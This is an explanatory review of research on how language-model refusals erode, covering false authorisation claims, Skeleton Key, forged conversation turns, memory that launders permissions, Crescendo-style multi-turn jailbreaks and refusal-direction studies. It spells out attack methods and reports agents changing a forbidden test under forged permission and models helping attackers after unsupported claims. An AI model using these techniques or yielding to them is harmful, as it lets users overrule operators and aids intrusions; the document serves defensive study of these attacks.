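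An invented choice can weaken a refusal by leaving out options so that the forbidden act looks best, even if the model doesn't believe in anyone's authority. If a customer says the assistant must either pay for a kettle or break the law, paying is the better of the two. But the assistant could also decline and name a manager, and it may never consider this if it compares only the options the customer listed.

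### Commands and facts

Developers' main answer to false commands is the *instruction hierarchy*, the trained ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which proposed it, compared the models of the time, which lacked one, to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, give a precise rule for applying the ranking. In slightly different notation, it is:

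$$R_k = R_{k-1} \cap A_k \ \text{ if this leaves any reply; if not, } \ R_k = R_{k-1}.$$

$R_0$ is the set of all possible replies, $A_k$ is the set that the instructions at rank $k$ allow, and $R_k$ is the set that remains after that rank. The model starts at the top rank and, at each rank, keeps only the remaining replies that the instructions there allow. If that would leave no replies, it ignores those instructions. The shop's rule removes every reply that grants a refund on day 45, so the model ignores the customer's demand for one. It follows a request to answer in French because many of the remaining replies are in French.

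Suppose the shop's rule allows late refunds that a manager has approved, and the customer writes that a manager approved this one. This claim affects which replies the shop's rule allows, even though it isn't an instruction and doesn't conflict with anything. The formula has no step for checking whether the claim is true. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), an instruction's privilege depends on how much the system's designer trusts its source, and existing training methods tie that trust to fixed role labels. The model can tell from a label that a customer wrote the sentence, but not whether a manager approved the refund. The assistant also can't simply disregard what customers report, because it needs them to say which order they mean and what is wrong with it.

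The shop's actual rule has no exception for managers' approvals, so the assistant should reject the customer's claim. If it accepts the claim, it lets a user overrule the shop. Training on the instruction hierarchy can reduce this kind of error. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini on tasks in which a high-ranking instruction conflicts with a message written by an attacking model. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model also better resisted fake system messages, which resemble the invented rule.

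Guo and colleagues graded each training task with a short program, so the correct answer had to follow from the high-ranking instruction alone. That excludes cases like the conditional refund, where the answer depends on whether the manager really approved it. Conflicts between commands aren't fully solved either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary between ranks brittle, citing evaluations from 2024 and 2025 in which commercial models gave too much weight to lower-ranking requests.

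### Skeleton Key

In 2024, Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* described an early attack that used an invented rule. The user asks the model to amend its guidelines so that it attaches a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing to give them. Once the model agrees, the user can ask for forbidden content directly. In tests that April and May, the attack worked on seven models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Microsoft says the models complied fully across its test tasks but gives no success rates.

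GPT-4 resisted the attack when the text came in a user message, but not when the user put the same text in a system message, which ranks higher. This suggests that GPT-4 had learned to tell the two kinds of message apart. Most products don't let users write system messages, but anyone who calls the model through its API can.

Microsoft told the affected vendors about the attack before publishing it so they could choose their own fixes, but its account doesn't describe what they changed. Microsoft added detection of the attack to Prompt Shields, its filter for models hosted on its Azure cloud service, and updated its Copilot assistants. A fixed text like this would probably have little effect on recent Claude models, which resisted nearly all the standard templates in Franco's tests.

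### What an unsupported claim achieves in tests

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how a bare claim of authorisation affects models that approve or refuse other programs' requests. Across nine open models, adding the claim raised approval of 754 harmful requests from 15.6% to 29.8% on average, and approval of 250 unsafe tool actions from 53.0% to 73.5%. Approval rose in every model. The models were judging requests from other programs, so the results may not carry over exactly to a model that has to write the harmful answer itself.

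Hu also wrote 40 borderline requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to company data, which would be fine with real authorisation. Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% when a note marked the authorisation as unverified, 60% when the note simply stated it, and 61% when the note called it verified. For all nine open models in this test, approval rates with the plain statement and the "verified" note were within 6 percentage points of each other. The word "verified" was also only text, so a model that trusts it has not checked the authorisation. The "unverified" label worked partly as a general warning, since it also cut Llama's approval of harmless requests from 70% to 40%.

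Newer commercial models did better when the claim contradicted an explicit rule. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave coding agents seven repair tasks, each with a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The system prompt forbade changing the test, but in some runs a forged message said that someone in charge had authorised the change. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the test in 3 of 52 runs with the forged permission and in none of 150 runs without it.

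Sol made two of the three changes, both in the seven runs where it had unrestricted tools. Gemini made the third and undid it on the next turn, while Fable never changed the test. If the forged message had no effect, there would be only about a 1.6% chance of all three changes falling among the 52 runs. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they reuse the same seven tasks, so the evidence for a small effect is suggestive at best.

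The experiment also nearly tests an invented choice, because the agents seemed to have to either fail the task or break the rule. They left the test alone in 199 of 202 runs. But the prompt's list of possible responses included asking for clarification, escalating to a human and stopping. An attacker who invents a choice would try to hide those options, and Zhang didn't test that.

Some null results are weak evidence about whether claimed authority matters. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), agents made unauthorised requests in all 60 cases that lacked approval, whether or not a message claimed authority, so the claim couldn't have raised the rate. In another test in the study, no agent reported an unsupported claim as verified under either condition.

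A model can also accept a user's false identity without conceding anything else. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user had helped develop them, and all five rejected the claim. Abbas and Xu then asked the models to test the claim by questioning the user. Claude declined, and ChatGPT said that good answers would show knowledge but not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers without an answer key, and accepted the user as a developer.

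Even so, Qwen and Mistral replied that the new status gave the user no extra access, and Llama still refused to reveal server names and passwords. This is weak evidence that their refusals hadn't weakened, because Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral what had changed but didn't follow up with forbidden requests, and a model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong. The result does show that researchers need to measure what a model does after it accepts a claim, since acceptance alone may not change its behaviour.

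### What real attackers claimed

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of files that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' machines. The files included prompt histories, instruction files and stored memories. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had exposed the files online by mistake. Some attackers had used the tools to steal passwords, run scams or build software that floods websites with traffic. Others were looking for security flaws, possibly with permission.

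Talos reports that simply saying the user had permission was enough to get past refusals "most of the time", and it found no sophisticated tricks. Attackers commonly claimed to own the equipment, or said the work was for a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Talos doesn't count how many such claims the attackers made or how many the models rejected, so "most of the time" can't be turned into a success rate.

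In one case, an operator wanted to send mass emails disguised as account updates. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with the sender and called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model reversed its judgment and itself suggested that the other companies' names in the data were internal labels. Elsewhere in the logs, the operator had described the lists as other services' audiences.

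The reversal came after several exchanges, but a single unsupported claim produced it. Because the claim worked at once, the case is evidence of a false permission rather than of refusals wearing down as turns accumulate. Another log is evidence against such wearing down. The model built a basic attack tool for a man who said he was stress-testing his home network, then objected more and more strongly as it learned more about his targets.

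The models also applied different standards from one conversation to the next. A model working for one Brazilian operator refused to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation. In other conversations, the same operator briefly claimed to own the site or server, and password attacks followed. Some models asked suspected novices for a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope for the test. Unlike a bare claim of ownership, a link at least gives the model something to check.

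The recovered logs show that simple claims sometimes get serious help from a model, but they can't show how often, because they aren't a random sample of attacks. They come from people careless enough to expose their files, and an attacker who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to find. Talos also couldn't always tell criminals from genuine testers, and a model hasn't failed if it believes a genuine tester. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

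These results seem at odds with Zhang's experiment, in which current models almost always rejected a forged permission. A difference in the rules may explain this. Zhang's system prompt forbade the act, so the forged message contradicted a higher-ranking instruction. For most of the attackers' requests, the work was legitimate or not depending on who owned the target, which the instruction hierarchy can't be used to determine. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

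### Spies posing as security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a similar deception by a better-resourced group. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

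To get Claude to take part, the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. In a shorter summary, Anthropic adds that they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm, so they combined an invented permission with an assigned role. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to the deception, but the operators also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. We can't tell how much of Claude's cooperation the false claim explains without seeing how Claude responds to the same tasks when the claim is left out.

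The cover story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then banned the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report that the campaign's operating model, running attacks with autonomous agents, has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This doesn't show that the same cover story still works.

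### Permissions that outlast the conversation

A false claim carries over into new conversations if it is saved in the model's memory. One scammer in the Talos logs saved a note describing himself as a security tester whose targets had all given prior approval. The software supplied that note in every later session, so he didn't have to repeat the claim. Another attacker configured his coding tool to approve 121 command patterns in advance, which let it run matching commands with few interruptions. He was entitled to approve commands on his own computer, but he couldn't give permission for the owners of the servers those commands reached.

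Memory software can also create false permissions by accident. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and save them for later. Both turned a passing remark that a user named Alice had been promoted into an unqualified statement that she had administrator clearance. A simpler store that kept the original wording didn't do this.

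Kwon then gave a note about Alice's clearance to models that decided on access requests, and varied how the note described it. Her real clearance was "viewer", the lowest level. The table shows how often each model granted her access she shouldn't have had.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that she is an administrator | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
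| Adds that a user said so | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Cites an official record, falsely | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Says she is "probably" an administrator | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Says the clearance was never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% recurs because of the mix of requests in the test, so it shouldn't be counted as many separate measurements. Naming a user as the source made a large difference only on Haiku, whereas expressing doubt sharply reduced wrongful access on every model. Memory software that removes the doubt therefore removes what reduced wrongful access. When Kwon also gave three of the models a reliable staff directory, they granted no wrongful access and still approved legitimate requests. Checking authorisation against the directory works because its contents don't depend on what anyone wrote in the chat.

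A model's memory can come to contain a false permission without anyone lying. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example in which a manager first lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limits the permission to lunches. A later accounting record lists the caterer under lunches and refreshments. The model that maintains the memory wrongly records this label as a permission, and a second model, which is given only the memory, orders refreshments that the buyer is no longer allowed to buy.

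Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When the writers updated a structured memory piece by piece, the models acting on it carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests on average, compared with 0.8% when the writers built the memory once from the full history. Once the memory contained a false permission, the acting models followed it in 99.0% of trials. Because the memory allowed these actions, a test of the models' willingness to break rules would not have detected the problem.

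In the shop, the assistant might end a chat by noting that the customer says a manager approved the refund. If a later summary shortens this to "manager approved refund", the next day's assistant will read the customer's claim as the shop's own record. Hu found that five memory models left out this kind of qualifier in 36% to 90% of their notes, even though the original text had marked the authorisation as unverified.

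### Forged earlier turns

An attacker may also be able to edit the conversation history directly. Some interfaces accept this history from the client, the program at the user's end, and pass it to the model. Developers need this feature to continue a saved conversation or supply examples. But if a shop's server uses a transcript sent back by the customer's browser without checking it, the customer could change what the assistant appears to have said. In an ordinary chat window, the company keeps the transcript, so the user can only add messages.

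A forged assistant reply shouldn't carry any authority of its own. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types of four common interfaces into tool, user and system levels, and it gives the model's own outputs no instruction level. But a forged reply can still contain false facts. If it includes a false report that the assistant looked up the manager's approval, the model may treat the lookup as done and skip it. Deleting a genuine refusal could also help an attacker, since adding refusals to the history lowered compliance in the role-play study.

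Forged messages differ from the invented dialogues in many-shot jailbreaking, which sit inside one long user message and carry the user's label. A forged turn carries the assistant's label, and a forged system message would carry the shop's. The hierarchy helps the attacker when the system message is forged, because the model has learned to put system messages above everything the real customer writes. GPT-4's response to Skeleton Key is an example of this. The model can't detect the forgery from the label, so the shop's server has to control who can write each type of message.

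## What do the middle turns of a conversation do?

The middle turns of an attack can give the model examples of itself agreeing to something close to the forbidden request. The last request then looks like a small addition to what the model has just accepted, even if it is far outside the rule. In one direct test, the same final message succeeded up to 33 percentage points more often after four earlier turns than on its own. But those turns made almost no difference on some models, and some other early turns make refusals more likely.

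### From 31 days to 60

Suppose a customer's kettle is 60 days old and the shop gives refunds for only 30 days. The customer first asks whether it would be fair to turn away someone who was one day late. The assistant says this would be harsh. The customer then brings up a buyer who came on day 35 after a late delivery, and the assistant, having just accepted day 31, says an exception would be reasonable. Finally, the customer asks for a refund on the kettle.

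| Case | Days beyond the previous case | Days beyond the shop's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Day 31 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 35 | 4 | 5 |
| Day 60 | 25 | 30 |

The last step is the largest in days, but by then the assistant is answering a different question. At the start, it had to decide whether a purchase was less than 30 days old, which has a definite answer. After two exceptions, it has to decide how late is too late, and its instructions don't cover that. The rule is still in the system prompt, but the most recent and most similar cases in the conversation are the assistant's own exceptions. Those exceptions were only opinions, so the shop loses no money until the refund on day 60, which costs it the price of a kettle.

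A made-up tolerance shows how the steps add up. Say the assistant accepts any case within 25 days of the one it compares it with. Day 60 is 30 days from the shop's limit, so a direct request fails. It is only 25 days from day 35, so the same request succeeds after the build-up. In general, if each case may lie up to $\delta$ beyond the last, then after $n$ steps a customer can reach

$$x_n = x_0 + n\delta,$$

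where $x_0$ is the limit in the rule. There is no ceiling, because more steps always reach further. An assistant that compares every case with $x_0$ instead never moves more than $\delta$ from the rule, however long the conversation.

### The human foot in the door

Psychologists call a similar pattern the *foot-in-the-door effect*. Someone who has agreed to a small request is more likely to agree to a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) demonstrated this in two experiments in *Compliance without Pressure*. In the second, the effect appeared even though different people made the two requests.

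The effect is moderate and not always reliable. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pooled 37 results where both requests were for something helpful, such as promoting a blood drive and then giving blood. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). By a standard conversion, if 30% of people would agree to the larger request on its own, about 49% would agree after the smaller one. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* repeated the original experiment and found that in 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied the delay between the requests and who made the second one, and the technique did not raise agreement in one of the four combinations.

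This effect explains little about why multi-turn attacks work, though papers on those attacks often cite it. The evidence from people mostly concerns good deeds that lead to more good deeds, whereas an attacker wants the model to break a rule. In a separate analysis of 132 results, Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable sign that one bad act leads to another. People who had done something bad were somewhat more likely to do something good afterwards.

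Psychologists also don't agree on a single cause. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) lists six processes that may contribute, including commitment and self-perception, in which people conclude from their own behaviour that they are helpful. A model could produce the same pattern without any of these processes, because its training text is full of people who behave consistently and its earlier replies are part of the input for the next one. Some models show the opposite pattern, as the nine in the door-in-the-face experiment did.

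### Three explanations for the models

The assistant may grant the refund on day 60 because refusing would contradict its own earlier text, which says twice that lateness alone is no reason to refuse. A second possibility is that its standard of comparison has shifted, so it judges day 60 against days 31 and 35 and would do so whoever had raised those cases. The third is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to want or believe. After two friendly exchanges, it is clear which answer this customer hopes for.

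In an ordinary conversation, all three affect the model in the same direction. To separate their effects, researchers would have to change one feature of the build-up at a time and see whether the build-up still raises the number of refunds.

| Change to the build-up | Own earlier text | Shifted standard | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's statements appear in a pasted document, not in its replies | Smaller effect | Same effect | Same effect |
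| A different customer makes the last request | Same effect | Same effect | Smaller effect |
| A neutral list of late-refund cases replaces the discussion | No effect | Same effect | No effect |

Existing evidence addresses parts of this. The invented dialogues in many-shot jailbreaking weaken the target model's refusals, so examples can work even when the model didn't write them. But Laban and Hayashi found that models stick to their own premature answers during ordinary tasks, which favours the first explanation. The most detailed tests of a model's earlier replies come from the paper that introduced Crescendo.

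### Crescendo and the model's own words

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) designed Crescendo, an attack in which each message builds on the model's last reply and the attacker rarely has to name the goal. Working by hand, with up to four attempts per task, they succeeded on nearly all of ten tasks with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. An automated version succeeded in 56.2% of attempts on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. At least one of ten attempts succeeded for 98% of the 50 requests on GPT-4 and 100% on Gemini Pro.

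To find out why the method worked, the researchers analyzed one short conversation with Llama 2 70B. The goal was mild: to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about swearing in general, and the second asked about the particular word. The third asked for the paragraph but referred to the word only as "it". The researchers estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot".

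| Messages sent | Compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last names the word | Under 1% |

Dropping the first message cut compliance with the third from 99.9% to 17.3%, so an early turn can strongly affect compliance even when the last two messages stay the same. Some of that influence was helpful, because the first message corrected a mistaken refusal to answer a question about the history of a word.

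The bottom row is the most informative. Russinovich and colleagues take it to show that using the model's own output works better than stating the task. But the model had the same earlier exchanges in its context in both cases, and the user wanted the same thing. If the model had simply been staying consistent with its earlier text or pleasing the user, naming the word should not have mattered so much. It seems more likely that the model still treated the task as forbidden but failed to recognise it in the vaguer wording. This result comes from one task on one old model, however, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

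In another test, the researchers put the model's previous reply back into the conversation one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose with each added sentence, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. The probability still reached about 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, so no single phrase was responsible. They didn't try putting the same sentences in a user message, which would have shown whether it mattered that the model had written them. A simpler test suggests that it may not matter. When the researchers added increasingly angry sentences of their own to a short text, the model became more likely to continue it with a swear word, even though it hadn't agreed to anything.

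Conversations that worked on one model often worked when replayed on another, but usually less well than a conversation adapted to the target. For two of the hardest tasks, the success rate fell to nearly zero. This may be partly because the replayed messages sometimes referred to things the new model had never written, which would weaken any attack that depends on the target's own replies. The models may also have had different limits.

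### What vendors changed

Russinovich and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft about the Crescendo attack three months before publication. One of the five worked with them to improve its filters. Microsoft explained in an April 2024 blog post that its filter had missed the attack because no single message was a threat and each step contained "just a small additional ask". The company changed the filter to check the whole preceding conversation, added a separate AI system trained to detect attacks, and updated the technology behind its Copilot assistants. It reports that giving its existing detectors more of the conversation alone made Crescendo significantly less effective, but gives no figures.

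*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that multi-turn attacks still worked on a model trained with "circuit breakers", a method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful output. Earlier work had found that this method cut the average success rate of various single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but automated Crescendo attacks still scored 54.2%. The automated scorer sometimes counted responses as successes that did not meet the researchers' own definition. In the same month, Russinovich and Salem wrote in *Crescendo* (2025) that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from filters on the model's output. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account of its new input filter, especially as Russinovich is a chief technology officer at the company.

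### The same last message with and without its history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, ran a more direct test on newer models. They had GPT-5 write 1,500 scripts of five messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each target model received the last message once after the other four and once on its own. The attacker used the same wording and got one attempt in both cases, so neither phrasing nor extra attempts can explain a difference.

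| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
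| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On illegal activities, the history raised the attack success rate by 32.8 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 2.6 for GPT-5 nano, though the increase for GPT-5 nano could be due to chance. The conversion used for the human studies puts the effect at about 2.35 standard deviations for GPT-4o mini, more than five times the human average, and 0.13 for GPT-5 nano. If the models were copying the human tendency, the effect would be unlikely to vary this much between models from one company.

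The results for offensive content are harder to interpret because the judge was told to count an answer as a success if it contained quotation marks or any elaboration. In one published success, GPT-5 opens by labeling its reply as fictional and adds that it endorses nothing. Kumarappan and Mujoo report that the judge agreed with human reviewers 98% of the time, but the reviewers used the same instructions, so their agreement shows only that the judge applied them correctly. The loose standard may explain why the success rates for the GPT models were above 70% even without any conversation history.

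The illegal-activity scripts also combined normalising turns with a claimed purpose. The last message gave a professional reason for asking, even when the researchers sent it alone, and the message before it was already close to the final request. Most of the increase could therefore come from one late concession rather than a gradual shift over four turns.

The scripts had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and Kumarappan and Mujoo call Gemini nearly immune. In several cases a filter stopped Gemini before it wrote anything, and the test counted this as a refusal, so the result reflects both the model and its filter. The scripts for each kind of content also followed a single fixed pattern. Most of Cisco's adaptive multi-turn attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, so resistance to one pattern does not reliably predict how a model family handles others.

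### Which turns an attack needs

Only some steps in a build-up contribute. He and colleagues took finished attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time, and had the target model answer the unchanged last message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of the removals turned the harmful reply into a safe one, and 52.9% made no difference. In the kettle example, removing day 31 changes nothing, because day 35 is still within the 25-day tolerance. Removing day 35 leaves a gap of 29 days, so the refund fails.

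The split into needed and unneeded turns is approximate. Models sample their replies, so a successful attack may fail the second time even with no turns removed. If that happened in 30% of cases, 30% of turns would appear necessary even if none were. The method can also miss a turn that matters when another turn has the same effect. If the customer gets the assistant to accept two separate cases on day 35, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both would appear unnecessary.

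A turn's effect also depends on its position. He and colleagues note that a message the model would refuse near the start can get an answer later, once other turns have prepared for it. They compared how harmful the attacker's messages were at each stage of successful and failed attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, and found that the most effective pacing differed between the two models. A fixed limit on how quickly a conversation may approach a sensitive subject would therefore suit some models better than others.

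### When early turns make refusals more likely

Early turns can also make a later refusal more likely. In *Analogy-based Multi-Turn Jailbreak against Large Language Models*, Wu, Huang and colleagues wrote two versions of a three-turn conversation for each of ten harmful requests. In one version, the first two turns contained a sensitive word such as "bomb". In the other, a harmless term such as "steam train" replaced it. Both versions ended with the same request, which the model was more likely to refuse after the sensitive word. Adding a refusal to the history made the model even more likely to refuse. Kumarappan and Mujoo noticed while developing their scripts that mentioning the sensitive topic more often led to more refusals, but they give no numbers.

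This seems to contradict the Crescendo test, in which talk about swearing made a swear word easier to obtain. The severity of the subject may explain the difference, since bombs call for more caution than bad language. Different models may also respond differently. Either way, mentioning a subject early doesn't reliably make a model less likely to refuse requests about it later.

Refusals seem to persist into later turns more consistently, though how strongly depends on the model. He and colleagues found that attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely succeeded after a refusal in the first two of five turns, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still succeed. The models might have refused those requests anyway, so this comparison can't show that the early refusal had an effect. The role-play study is better evidence because its researchers inserted refusals into otherwise identical histories and compliance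 fell.

The Crescendo paper offers similar evidence. Its automated attack could delete a refused message from the conversation and try another, as the edit button in some chat products allows. Without deletions, the attack on GPT-4 succeeded every time on some tasks but became much harder on others. Giving the attacker more rounds made up for only part of the loss, which suggests that deletion helped by removing the refusal as well as by allowing another try.

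For the shop, this is a reason to have the assistant state the 30-day limit clearly the first time a late refund comes up, even hypothetically. The same carry-over can hurt honest users. If a model wrongly refuses a chemistry student's first question, that refusal stays in the history and may make the model more likely to refuse the next harmless question. A new conversation may then work better, as it did for users who repeated a refused story request.

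## What changes inside the model as the conversation grows?

When a conversation builds gradually toward a harmful request, the model's internal state as it produces a harmful answer looks more like its state for harmless text, and the system prompt has less influence on it. Some experiments have shown that changing a model's internal state directly can switch refusals on or off, but none has yet proved that the shift during a gradual conversation makes the refusal fail. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models, many of them small, because outside researchers can't examine the internal states of commercial ones.

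### Hidden states and attention

Each layer of a language model adds to a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token (4,096 numbers in Llama-3-8B). The model uses the last token's final state to select the next token, so earlier messages can affect the reply only through that state.

It gets there through *attention*, the step in each layer that draws on earlier tokens. For the token at position $t$, the model gives each token $j$ up to that point a weight:

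$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i \leq t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The model computes the vector $q_t$ from the current token's state and $k_j$ from the other token's state, each with $d$ entries, and the weight is large when the two match well. The weights add up to 1, so weight given to new tokens leaves less for the old ones. If every token got equal weight, a 200-token system prompt would get half the total after 200 tokens of conversation and 5% after 3,800. Real models weight tokens very unequally, and each layer has several *attention heads* that do this calculation in parallel with different results.

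### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmful}} h \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{harmless}} h$$

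They repeated this at every layer and at several positions just before the reply, then kept the vector $r$ that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions.

Adding $r$ to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. To remove the direction, the researchers subtracted the part of each state that lies along it:

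$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot h),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. The models then answered many harmful requests they had refused before. Both experiments are interventions, because they changed the state and kept the text the same. They show that this direction can control refusal, but not that a conversation weakens refusals by acting on it.

Even in this study, the direction didn't fully explain refusal. With the direction permanently removed, Llama 2 7B produced harmful content for 79.9% of requests without a system prompt, but 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. Llama 2 must therefore have had another, context-dependent way to avoid producing harmful content.

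### A state that crosses a boundary

Suppose a shop assistant's hidden state has only two numbers. The first is high when a request breaks a rule, and the second is high when an exception seems reasonable. Forbidden requests average (4, 1) and permitted ones average (1, 4), so subtracting the permitted average from the forbidden one gives (3, −3). The assistant refuses whenever the first number is larger than the second. A customer then asks for a late refund several times, each time after a longer build-up.

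| What the assistant has already agreed to | State at the refund request | First minus second | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | Refuses |
| Time limits can be hard on people | (3.5, 2.0) | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Also, a late delivery isn't the customer's fault | (3.0, 2.5) | 0.5 | Refuses |
| Also, some goodwill would be fair | (2.8, 3.3) | −0.5 | Pays |

Someone who saw only the replies would see three identical refusals and then a sudden failure, although the state had been moving throughout. When the assistant pays, it still registers the broken rule fairly strongly. Adding a third of the refusal direction, (1, −1), to the last state gives (3.8, 2.3), and the assistant refuses again. Removing the direction from the first state gives (2.5, 2.5), and the assistant no longer refuses even the direct request.

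A real model's internal state has thousands of numbers, and nobody can identify one that represents "an exception seems reasonable". The boundary between refusing and complying is also less sharp, because the same state can lead to different replies.

### One direction or several

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed by intervention that a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful. The toy assistant also represents the request as harmful when it pays, as did the models in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on single role-play messages.

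*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacked an ability or enough information. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) controlled refusals without estimating the refusal direction, but notes that this doesn't prove refusal involves more than one direction.

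A model may keep more of its resistance than a fall along one refusal direction suggests. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to have several refusal directions. On Llama-3-8B, adding any one of three of these directions cut compliance to below 10%. Jailbreak prompts weakened five directions by 10% to 58% but didn't suppress all of them.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that when a model reasons in writing before it replies, both the written reasoning and the hidden states influence whether it refuses. When the researchers steered the hidden states but kept the original reasoning, the reasoning partly counteracted the change. Many current commercial models reason this way, so results from older open models may describe only part of what happens inside these newer models.

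### The same answer after more turns

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft give the closest look at what happens inside a model during a gradual attack. They studied Llama-3-8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers. For each model they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that labels a hidden state as harmful or harmless, using data from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. The probes labelled over 99% of the held-out tokens correctly.

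The researchers then carried out five successful Crescendo attacks by hand. They kept each final harmful answer word for word and changed only how much of the conversation came before it, from the last exchange alone to the whole history. The probe tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens harmful as they included more turns. The largest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last exchange, though one of the five conversations didn't follow this pattern. The share of tokens labelled harmful rose considerably when they replaced the history with a direct statement of the harmful request.

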